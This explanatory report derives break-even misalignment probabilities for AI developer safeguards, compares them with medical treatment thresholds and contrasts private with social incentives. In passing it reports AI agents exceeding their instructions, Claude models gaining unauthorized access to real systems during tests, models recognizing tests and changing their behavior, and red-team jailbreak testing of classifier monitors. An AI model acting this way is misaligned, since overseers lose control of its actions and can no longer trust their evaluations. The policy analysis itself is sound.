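# Private and social break-even thresholds for AI developer safeguards

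## What a break-even misalignment probability is

An AI model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developer did not intend. A safeguard is any costly measure that makes a misaligned model less likely to cause a catastrophe. Examples include monitoring what the model does, restricting who can use it, testing it for longer and delaying its release. Nobody can yet be certain whether an advanced model is misaligned, so a developer choosing safeguards has to act on a credence, which is the probability that a decision-maker gives to a claim. The break-even misalignment probability, or threshold for short, is the credence in misalignment at which a safeguard's expected benefit equals its cost. The safeguard is worth its cost only when the credence is above the threshold.

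The threshold depends on whose costs and losses it includes. A developer and society can agree on how likely a model is to be misaligned and still disagree about whether a safeguard is worthwhile, because the developer pays for the safeguard but would bear only part of the damage it prevents.

### Whether to delay a release

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization", meaning doing only what its user had asked for and allowed. Jain described a trade-off. A model that keeps strictly to its instructions may also give up when a task gets difficult, and Astra gave up less readily than earlier models. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont,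 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions.

In the simplest case, a developer has a finished model and can release it now or first spend some months on more monitoring and testing. Waiting costs money for staff and computers, users go without a better product in the meantime, and rivals may catch up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepted drawbacks of this kind in November 2026 when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no specific incident prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than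 a few months apart.

The developer pays for the delay whether or not the model is misaligned, but the benefit comes only if the extra work prevents a catastrophe that a misaligned model would have caused. The choice therefore depends partly on how probable the developer thinks misalignment is, which is hard to estimate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Readers will disagree about whether this shows that the models ignore limits or that they believed what the testers told them. More testing may not settle the question, because Anthropic's models sometimes recognized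 a test and changed their behavior, as Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the credence that the model is misaligned, *C* the dollar cost of the safeguard, and *L* the dollar loss if a catastrophe happens. Suppose a misaligned model causes a catastrophe with probability *q₀* if the developer releases it without the safeguard, and with a smaller probability *q₁* if the developer adopts the safeguard. For simplicity, assume an aligned model never causes this kind of catastrophe.

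1. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is *p* × *q₀* × *L*.
2. With the safeguard, the expected loss plus the cost is *C* + *p* × *q₁* × *L*.
3. The safeguard is worth adopting when the second sum is smaller than the first. Writing *d* for the fall in the probability of catastrophe, *q₀* − *q₁*, this means *C* < *p* × *d* × *L*.
4. Dividing both sides by *dL* gives the rule: adopt the safeguard when ***p* > *C*/(*dL*)**.

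The right-hand side is the threshold. It doubles if the safeguard costs twice as much, and halves if the safeguard works twice as well or the catastrophe would be twice as bad. If *C* is larger than *dL*, the threshold is above 100 percent, and the safeguard would not be worth its cost even to someone certain that the model was misaligned.

A break-even probability exists only if *d* is greater than zero. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI development depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view that the chance of disaster is fixed. If it were fixed, *d* would be zero, and no safeguard would be worth anything at any credence.

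The derivation also assumes that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, so that a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion is as bad as losing $1 billion for certain. Most people who buy insurance are more cautious than that, and a decision-maker who shared their caution would adopt the safeguard at a credence somewhat below *C*/(*dL*).

The formula also takes *d* as known, which is a strong assumption because nobody has run trials in which misaligned models cause catastrophes. A risk-neutral decision-maker who is uncertain about *d* can still use the formula with the average value of *d*, because the expected benefit depends on that average. For example, a developer who thinks *d* is equally likely to be 1 or 9 percentage points should use 5 points. Calculating a threshold for each value and then averaging the two thresholds gives an answer nearly three times too high.

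Finally, the formula assumes that the developer incurs the cost *C* whether or not the model is misaligned. This is about right for a delay or a round of testing. It is less accurate for a monitor that interrupts the model whenever it detects something suspicious, because much of the cost may come from false alarms on a model that isn't misaligned. Such cases need a slightly more general formula, which has existed in medicine for half a century.

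### The treatment threshold in medicine

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease has to be before treating it does more good than harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out their answer. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the net benefit of treatment to a patient who has it, and *H* the net harm to a patient who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when *p* × *B* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *H*, so the threshold is *H*/(*B* + *H*), or equivalently 1/(1 + *B*/*H*).

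Habbema's *Clinical decision theory* (1995) gives the example of a patient who may have a deep vein clot. Blood thinners treat the clot but can cause fatal bleeding. Habbema estimates that 10 percent of patients with a clot die without treatment and 2 percent die with it, a benefit of 8 percentage points. Among patients without a clot, the treatment kills 1 percent. The threshold is therefore 1/(8 + 1), or 11.1 percent. A doctor should treat the patient if the probability of a clot is above this threshold, even if the patient probably doesn't have one.

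The AI formula is a special case of the medical one. The decision-maker pays *C* whether or not the AI is aligned, so the harm in the aligned case is *C* and the net benefit in the misaligned case is *dL* − *C*. These add up to *dL*, and *H*/(*B* + *H*) becomes *C*/(*dL*). The same formula applies to Habbema's patient if the drug causes fatal bleeding equally often in both kinds of patient. The treatment then adds 1 point of mortality from bleeding and prevents 9 points of mortality from clots, which gives a threshold of 1/9. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends the medical threshold to treatments that sometimes fail, as AI safeguards normally do.

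A doctor can often order another test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between, where the test is worth its risk. In Habbema's example, a nearly conclusive X-ray examination of the veins kills 0.2 percent of patients. The test is worth using when the probability of a clot is between 2.5 and 80 percent.

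Delaying a model's release combines treatment and test. Extra monitoring acts like a treatment because it makes a catastrophe less likely if the model is misaligned. Extra testing helps only if the developer would act on a bad result by retraining or withholding the model. The simple formula can still cover both if *d* is the total reduction in the probability of catastrophe that the developer expects from the delay, including the reduction from tests that might find the problem and lead to a fix. Tests that a model can recognize give a smaller *d*.

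A medical example also shows why it matters which event the probability refers to. Djulbegovic and colleagues use a trial of rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, in patients who had already had one clot. A further clot formed in 7.1 percent of those on a placebo and 1.3 percent of those on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81 percent, while the drug added a 4.8 percent risk of bleeding. Treating the further clot as both the disease and the harm it causes counts the same event twice and gives a threshold of 83 percent, which is far from what doctors do in practice. If the disease is instead the tendency to form clots, which these patients certainly have, the threshold is how likely a further clot must be to justify the drug, which is 5.9 percent.

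It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a credence in catastrophe from AI in general. That number can't be compared with a threshold for misalignment in one model, because the threshold already allows for the chance that a misaligned model does no great harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates the probability of misalignment from the probability that it causes catastrophe. It rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in the company's models as "very unlikely", which is a claim about *p*. It also rates catastrophic harm from such misalignment, if it existed, as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, which is a claim about *q₁*.

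### Low credence and high threshold

A developer may refuse a safeguard because it has a low credence that its model is misaligned. It may also refuse because its threshold is high. This happens when the safeguard is very burdensome or gives the developer little protection, so that even a worrying credence falls below the threshold. Outsiders who see only the refusal can't tell which reason applies.

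Doctors are used to this distinction. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the treatment threshold for the same disease also depends on how ill the patient is and how much weight each clinician or patient gives to risks and benefits. In the rivaroxaban case, most patients regard a bleed as about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold from 5.9 to 4.4 percent. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate that their threshold is 0.3 percent. Two patients with the same 3 percent risk of another clot can therefore agree on the medical facts and still make opposite choices.

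Both reasons appear in the public argument over slowing AI down, often together. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives", which is a claim about credence. CBS News reports that other opponents of a slowdown say restrictions could let China overtake the United States. That is a claim about the downside of safeguards, and a person could accept it while thinking misalignment quite likely.

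Calling misalignment "very unlikely" doesn't establish that its probability is below the break-even threshold. A credence of 1 percent fits that description and is still above the threshold if the safeguard is cheap enough or guards against a large enough loss. If OpenAI compared its credence with a threshold when it decided to hold back Astra, its credence was above the threshold, but we can't infer either number from the decision.

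The two reasons call for different policy remedies. Better evidence about models can correct a credence that is too low. It does much less when a developer's threshold is too high, because the developer could accept every finding and still decline to pay. Changing its decision requires changing the costs and losses it faces. The rest of the analysis covers this problem of high thresholds. It takes the developer's credence as given and compares the minimum credence at which the developer would act with the minimum at which society would want it to.

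### The running example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a model ready for release and is considering a safeguard that combines a delay with extra monitoring and testing. The safeguard would cost the developer $0.2 billion. Users would lose another $2 billion in benefits while they waited for the model or used a more restricted version. If the model is misaligned, the safeguard cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent, so *d* is 5 percentage points.

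The catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, less than a tenth of the world's annual economic output, so the example describes a severe disaster far short of human extinction. The developer would bear $500 billion of this loss. Its counted share, the fraction of the total loss that enters its own calculation, is therefore 5 percent.

If the developer adopts the safeguard alone, it also runs a 2 percent chance of losing a lead worth $500 billion to rivals, an expected loss of $10 billion. This is its race cost, the amount it expects to lose to rivals because the safeguard slows or weakens its product. The sums are invented, but companies of this size exist. Anthropic's market value was around $1.3 trillion soon after its stock market debut in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

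| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost to the developer of running the safeguard | $0.2 billion |
| Benefit that users lose | $2 billion |
| Probability of catastrophe if the model is misaligned, without the safeguard | 10 percent |
| The same probability with the safeguard | 5 percent |
| Fall in that probability (*d*) | 5 percentage points |
| Total loss in a catastrophe (*L*) | $10 trillion |
| Part of that loss borne by the developer | $500 billion (counted share of 5 percent) |
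| Value of the developer's lead over rivals | $500 billion |
| Chance of losing the lead by adopting the safeguard alone | 2 percent |
| Race cost | $10 billion |

The developer's share of the damage from a catastrophe and the value of its lead are both $500 billion by coincidence, and either could change without the other. The formula takes only one cost and one loss, but the table lists several of each, and the developer and society will use different ones.

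## Calculating the threshold for society

Society's threshold is based on every cost of the safeguard and every loss in a catastrophe, whoever bears them. In the running example, the safeguard costs the developer $0.2 billion to run and costs users $2 billion in lost benefits, so *C* is $2.2 billion. If the model is misaligned, the safeguard lowers the probability of a $10 trillion loss by 5 percentage points, so *dL* is $500 billion. Dividing $2.2 billion by $500 billion gives a threshold of 0.44 percent. The safeguard is worth its cost to society if the chance of misalignment is above roughly 1 in 230.

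This sum excludes the developer's $10 billion race cost. When customers move to a rival, the rival gains what the developer loses, so society is no poorer, provided the rival is equally careful.

The division is easy, but its inputs vary a lot in quality. Developers have measured some running costs quite precisely, while the figure for the safeguard's effectiveness is close to a guess.

### Running costs

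The most detailed published measurements are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, smaller AI models that read a conversation and block it if the user seems to be seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that adds only about 1 percent, by Anthropic's estimate.

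Much of the saving comes from checking most traffic with very little extra computation. A simple detector takes a weighted sum of internal numbers that the main model already computes as it writes an answer, and uses it to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. The detector sends the most suspicious 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores before refusing anything.

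For a developer that spends $20 billion a year on computing for its models, a 1 percent overhead would cost $0.2 billion a year, the figure in the running example. An overhead of 23.7 percent would cost $4.7 billion a year and raise society's threshold from 0.44 percent to about 1.3 percent. Engineering that reduces overhead can therefore justify a safeguard at a lower credence, even without new evidence about misalignment.

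These percentages cover only computing, not the salaries of the people who build and test the classifiers. They also exclude the cost of holding a model back, because a classifier runs alongside a model that is already on sale.

### What users lose

Users lose something whenever a classifier blocks a harmless request. The first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 conversations), though Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues ran the newer version in the background on a month of real traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. The improvement is probably smaller than the 0.38 and 0.05 figures suggest, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent.

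Safeguards on more capable models have been more intrusive. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported only that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5 percent of sessions. Flagged queries went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users lost only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. Anthropic says it tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. A developer can thus release early and block more harmless requests, or wait until it has a more accurate classifier.

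The average refusal rate also does not show who bears the loss. A biologist might lose most of the model's value while a novelist notices nothing. Anthropic expected many false alarms among legitimate biology users and accepted them because misuse of biology could be catastrophic. The safeguards on Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic says they will still block some benign uses as a safety margin.

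None of these measurements gives the dollar value of a blocked request. The $2 billion in the running example is an assumption, equivalent to $20 each for 100 million users. Society's threshold doesn't depend on how much of that benefit the developer could have turned into revenue.

### Lives lost during a delay

A delay may cause serious harm as well as inconvenience. If a new model would speed up medical research, some people will die waiting for treatments it would have helped to find.

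Economists convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US agencies use values of about this size.

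At $10 million a life, the $2 billion that users lose is equivalent to 200 deaths. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), so around 7 million would die during a six-week delay. If having the model six weeks earlier would have saved more than 1 in 36,000 of them, $2 billion is too low. Each additional thousand deaths would add $10 billion to the cost of the safeguard and 2 percentage points to the threshold, much more than any running cost above would add.

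Delaying one model might not cause so many deaths. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of human-level generality would quickly reduce death rates, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach patients. But a delay could still cause deaths years later if it pushed back a series of medical advances, which is more likely if the entire industry waits than if one developer does.

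Bostrom's main argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the probability that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

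The calculation leaves out future generations and counts a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years as slightly better than a guaranteed 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and some of his later models allow for this. He also says the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching. A developer considering a safeguard is usually choosing between launching now and launching later, and for that choice Bostrom's results are less one-sided. If launching today carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, the best delay in the basic timing model of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about eight months when safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, and 2.6 years when it reduces the risk by 50 percent a year. If the initial risk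 is 1 percent, it is best to launch at once unless safety work is extraordinarily fast. Bostrom also finds that if safety research speeds up once the finished system is available to study, a pause of months or a few years just before release is often best. So even someone who gives great weight to the deaths caused by waiting can favor the kind of delay in the running example, if it reduces the risk enough.

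In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) also finds that the largest risk worth taking depends heavily on whether AI would save lives. He calculates this risk for an imagined AI technology that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The parameter γ describes how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of income brings the same benefit, but when it is 2 or 3, the total benefit from income has an upper limit.

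| γ | Largest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | Largest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

Jones finds a γ of 2 or 3 more plausible than values of 1 or below. At 2 or 3, great wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a much larger one because they directly offset the years people stand to lose.

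These percentages are probabilities of extinction rather than misalignment, and they concern whether to use AI at all, so none of them is comparable with 0.44 percent. But they show how large *C* could become if a safeguard delayed benefits of this kind for long.

### Pricing a catastrophe

The example's $10 trillion loss equals one million deaths valued at $10 million each, with no other damage. If the model is misaligned, the safeguard prevents 5 percent of that loss, or 50,000 expected deaths. Its $2.2 billion cost equals 220 deaths, and dividing 220 by 50,000 gives the same threshold of 0.44 percent. The value of a life would cancel out if the costs and losses were all deaths, but it affects the threshold when the costs are mostly money and the losses mostly deaths. Valuing a life at $5 million would then halve the loss and double the threshold to 0.88 percent.

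At the same price of $10 million per life, the extinction of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. This is 8,000 times the loss in the example, and it lowers the threshold to about 1 in 1.8 million. The calculation applies an American value of life to a world that is much poorer on average, and it extends a price based on small risks to a very large one. As Jones notes, $10 million per life means paying $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is already more than a year of US output per person, so people can't pay ten times as much to avoid a risk ten times as large.

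Jones's 2025 paper handles this limit by treating safety as something people buy out of their income. In his model, a representative person decides what share of income to spend on reducing a one-time extinction risk and consumes the rest. The more this person spends, the more each further dollar of consumption is missed, so the best share stays below 100 percent however highly people value their lives. The best share, *s*, satisfies

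*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *η* is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Using figures that he considers cautious (0.01, 1 percent and 180), Jones gets 1.8 percent of national income.

Jones's fuller calculation starts with a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's income would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of income every year for the decade. When Jones varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the average is 8.1 percent. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. None of these calculations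 counts future generations. Including one, equal in size to the present population, raises the 15.8 percent to 29.5 percent.

However, the best amount to spend is zero in 33 percent of the simulations, even though everyone's life is at stake. In these cases the risk is small, spending does little to reduce it, or both. Jones applies a break-even rule like the one for *p*. With his starting assumptions, the first dollar spent on safety brings benefits worth about three dollars. If the extinction risk were a third as large, or about 0.33 percent, the first dollar would just break even.

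### Infinite losses

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so someone might treat the loss as infinite. The threshold *C*/(*dL*) would then be zero for any safeguard with a finite cost and some effect, and even the slightest suspicion of misalignment would justify using the safeguard.

This makes the decision depend entirely on whether *d* is positive, which can be hard to know. A safeguard that on balance raised the risk of extinction, however slightly, would be infinitely harmful. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help, or hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly afterwards. Even a tiny change in the estimated chance of such outcomes could therefore turn a safeguard from compulsory to forbidden. The rule also provides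 no way to choose between two effective safeguards, since both have infinite value.

The benefits of AI could be infinite too. In Jones's 2023 model, if γ is 1 or less, an AI that made everyone infinitely rich would be worth any risk of extinction short of certainty. With γ at 2, infinite wealth is worth a risk of only 7.1 percent, not much more than the 4.9 percent for fast growth. The effect of caring more about the distant future depends on whether AI also helps people live longer. As Jones lowers the rate at which he discounts the future, the acceptable risk falls toward zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because future people would live longer too.

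A weaker version of the claim is correct when the loss is finite but very large. A cheap safeguard can then be worthwhile at a very low credence, even if it reduces the risk only slightly. If extinction is valued as a loss of $80,000 trillion, a $2.2 billion safeguard that reduced its probability by only 0.001 percentage points would break even at a credence below 0.3 percent.

### Effectiveness and the range of answers

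Researchers have tested some safeguards thoroughly, but mostly against a different danger. Cunningham and colleagues had people try to get detailed answers about weapons past the classifiers. The testers found about 19 serious vulnerabilities per million attempts with the older design and about 5 per million with the newest system. The second rate is imprecise because it comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Still, after more than 1,700 hours, nobody had found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

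All the attackers in the tests were people trying to misuse a model. A misaligned model might do harm during ordinary work, without any exchange that looks like a request for a weapon, and it might learn what the monitor looks for. The tests therefore don't provide a value of *d* for misalignment, and neither Jones nor Bostrom measures one. Jones considers values from zero to 99 percent for the share of removable risk that a year's income would eliminate, and Bostrom uses the same range for the yearly progress of safety work.

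The 5 percentage points in the running example are just as uncertain. The table shows society's threshold when *L* and *d* are each ten times smaller or larger, with the cost fixed at $2.2 billion.

| Total loss (*L*) | *d* = 0.5 points | *d* = 5 points | *d* = 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 44 percent | 4.4 percent | 0.44 percent |
| $10 trillion | 4.4 percent | **0.44 percent** | 0.044 percent |
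| $100 trillion | 0.44 percent | 0.044 percent | 0.0044 percent |

The right-hand column applies only to a much more dangerous model than the one in the example, because a safeguard can't remove 50 percentage points of risk from a model with only a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

The threshold varies by a factor of 10,000 across the table, but someone with a credence of 1 percent would still want the safeguard in six of the nine cases. The exceptions are the three in which *dL* is $50 billion or less.

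Uncertainty about the size of the loss also tends to lower the threshold. A risk-neutral decision-maker who thinks losses of $1 trillion, $10 trillion and $100 trillion are equally likely should use the average, $37 trillion, just as they would use the average value of *d*. With *d* at 5 points, this gives a threshold of 0.12 percent, about a quarter of the original figure. The largest loss accounts for nearly all of the change, so ignoring it because it seems extreme makes the threshold too high.

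## Calculating the threshold for a developer with no rivals

The developer's threshold includes only the developer's own costs and losses. In the running example, the safeguard costs the developer $0.2 billion, and a catastrophe would cost it $500 billion. If the model is misaligned, the safeguard reduces the probability of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth $25 billion to the developer. Dividing $0.2 billion by $25 billion gives a threshold of 0.8 percent, nearly twice society's threshold of 0.44 percent.

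Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of misalignment is 0.6 percent. The safeguard then prevents an expected loss to society of $3 billion at a cost of $2.2 billion, so it is worth having. But the developer would bear $200 million of cost to prevent an expected loss to itself of $150 million, so it turns the safeguard down, even though a developer with no rivals has no race cost.

### Why the developer counts only part of the loss

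A company can't lose more than it owns. If it causes more damage than its assets can cover, it goes bankrupt, and the remaining victims get nothing unless the law makes an insurer or someone else pay. Anthropic's market value of around $1.3 trillion would cover at most 13 percent of $10 trillion in damage, and its shares would probably be worth much less after a catastrophe.

A company that would lose everything in a catastrophe has no additional financial reason to avoid a larger one. If the developer in the example has $500 billion in total and would lose all of it in any of the catastrophes below, its threshold is the same for each.

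| Total loss | Developer's counted share | Society's threshold | Developer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 50 percent | 4.4 percent | 0.8 percent |
| $10 trillion | 5 percent | 0.44 percent | 0.8 percent |
| $100 trillion | 0.5 percent | 0.044 percent | 0.8 percent |

For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer is more cautious than society, because it would bear half the damage but pays only a small part of the safeguard's cost. The developer becomes less cautious than society when the total loss exceeds $5.5 trillion.

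The developer may also expect to pay much less than its assets, because most victims would be outsiders who have to prove that the developer harmed them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread over many people, delayed or hard to trace. Responsibility may also be shared between the company that trains a model, another that builds a product on it and a third that uses the product. It is unclear how well existing liability law can deal with this.

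After the worst catastrophes, there might be no working court to order payment and nobody left to receive it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that liability can still deter a developer, because the same misalignment could cause either a survivable disaster or an existential one, and the developer can't tell which to expect. That is a reason to keep liability, but a risk-neutral developer would still leave out the existential part of the loss and count only the payments it expects to make after disasters in which courts still work.

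### Company leaders would die too

Someone might object that the people who run AI companies would also die in a human extinction, so they already have every reason to prevent it, however limited their company's assets are.

This would be a good answer if leaders gained no more than other people from skipping a safeguard. A threshold depends on the ratio of costs to losses, so someone who bore one eight-billionth of both the cost and the loss would have the same threshold as humanity. But a company leader has one life to lose, like anyone else, and bears far more than an average person's share of the safeguard's cost.

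An executive who owns 1 percent of the developer would lose about $2 million if the company paid for the $0.2 billion safeguard. Suppose that the catastrophe is extinction, that *d* is still 5 percentage points and that the executive values their own life at $10 million. Even if the model were certainly misaligned, the safeguard would be worth only $500,000 to them, so they would refuse it. Spread across humanity, the full $2.2 billion cost is about 28 cents per person, and the threshold probability of misalignment is about 1 in 1.8 million.

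Rich people may value their lives much more highly than this. If the executive valued their own life at $1 billion, their threshold would be 4 percent. If they also valued the lives of ten relatives and friends at $1 billion each, it would fall to 0.36 percent, which is still thousands of times higher than society's.

Caring about humanity makes a developer more cautious, but may not make them cautious enough. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone deciding whether to deploy a model with a 1 percent chance of being an existential threat. Canceling the project would badly damage their career, and they value the future of humanity highly, but less than ten times as much as their career. To them, the expected loss from a 1 percent risk to that future is less than a tenth of their career's value, so they will deploy the model if canceling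 would damage their career by more than a tenth.

In the discussion of *Stress Externalities More in AI Safety Pitches* (NickGabs, 2022), one participant compares AI developers to companies that emit carbon dioxide. The owners live in the same climate as everyone else, but their share of the damage may be small compared with their profits. The participant adds that a selfish person might accept a 10 percent chance of death for a 90 percent chance of vast wealth and control over the future. The same person would refuse the gamble if they gave full weight to everyone else's death.

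The objection is stronger when the main benefit of going ahead is one that everybody shares. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that benefit is a much longer life. A company leader who cared only about living longer would have about the same threshold as anyone else of the same age and health. The private and social thresholds would still differ if society also counted future generations, or if the leader also wanted profit or power.

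### Adopting a technology too early

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, derive how the timing of a new technology's adoption changes when companies count only part of the damage it could cause. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming, so it does best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

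A sector should switch when

yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss

where *μ* is the credence that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the loss is the long-run cost of being stuck. Dividing the gain by *λ* × *η* × loss gives a break-even credence with the same structure as *C*/(*dL*). The cost of waiting is the yearly gain, and waiting reduces the chance of being stuck.

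A private firm follows the same rule but counts only its own share of the damage. Its break-even credence is therefore higher, and it switches while society would still prefer to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and each firm counts only the square root of that figure, so it treats damage of four times output as two times. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, their formula implies that the last sector should switch after about 43 years but will switch after about 31. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, the figures are about 59 and 40 years. The best date is later for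 the faster-improving technology because a more powerful technology also does more damage.

Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order, because the sectors where it would harm society most are not always those where it would harm firms most. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

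These results assume that firms keep everything the new technology produces as profit, so society and the firm gain equally from adoption and differ only in the damage they count. Under that assumption, the $2 billion in lost benefits in the running example would all be lost profit for the developer. The safeguard would cost the developer $2.2 billion, and the developer's threshold would be 8.8 percent, 20 times society's. Real developers probably keep much less of the benefit, so they lose less when a safeguard delays it.

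### When users lose more than the developer

The developer in the example pays $0.2 billion of a total cost of $2.2 billion, or about 9 percent. It counts 5 percent of the loss in a catastrophe. Its threshold is higher than society's because 9 percent is more than 5 percent. In general,

developer's threshold = society's threshold × (developer's share of the cost ÷ its counted share).

If users would lose $5 billion instead of $2 billion, the total cost would be $5.2 billion and society's threshold would rise to 1.04 percent. The developer's threshold would still be 0.8 percent, because the developer doesn't count users' losses. Society's threshold would then be the higher of the two, so at a credence of 0.9 percent, the developer would adopt a safeguard that costs society more than it is worth. The two thresholds are equal when users lose $3.8 billion.

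Innovators usually keep little of the benefit they create, which makes a reversal more plausible. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that US innovators captured about 2 percent of the benefits of new technology in the second half of the twentieth century. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives his estimate as around 3 percent and finds a similar pattern for AI chatbots.

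In one survey, about 1,900 American users said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen payment of between $1 and $500. The average user would need an estimated $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users. AI companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was about $14 billion in 2025. Even if all of that had been profit from Americans, the companies would have received only about 8 percent of the $186 billion in combined user benefit and profit. The comparison leaves out sales to businesses, and people may respond differently to a hypothetical question than to a real offer.

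A developer that keeps even a small part of the benefit has more to lose from a delay. Suppose it would have kept 2 percent of the $5 billion as profit, in line with Nordhaus's estimate. The safeguard then costs it $0.3 billion, which raises its threshold to 1.2 percent, above society's 1.04 percent. Society's threshold would be higher only if the lost benefit were more than about $6.3 billion. If the developer kept 8 percent, its threshold would always be higher than society's, because each extra dollar of lost benefit would raise the developer's threshold by more. Society's threshold can be higher only when the developer's share of the benefit is smaller than its counted share of the loss.

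The survey's figure of $172 billion a year implies that six weeks without any AI tools would cost American users roughly $20 billion. The $2 billion in the running example is a tenth of this, and $5 billion is a quarter. Users who have to wait for a new model can still use older ones, so they lose only the improvement. For many people, that may be worth very little, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that half of users would give up AI tools for a month for about $11. Most of the value goes to a minority who care about these tools much more, so the cost of a delay depends mainly on how much the new model would help them.

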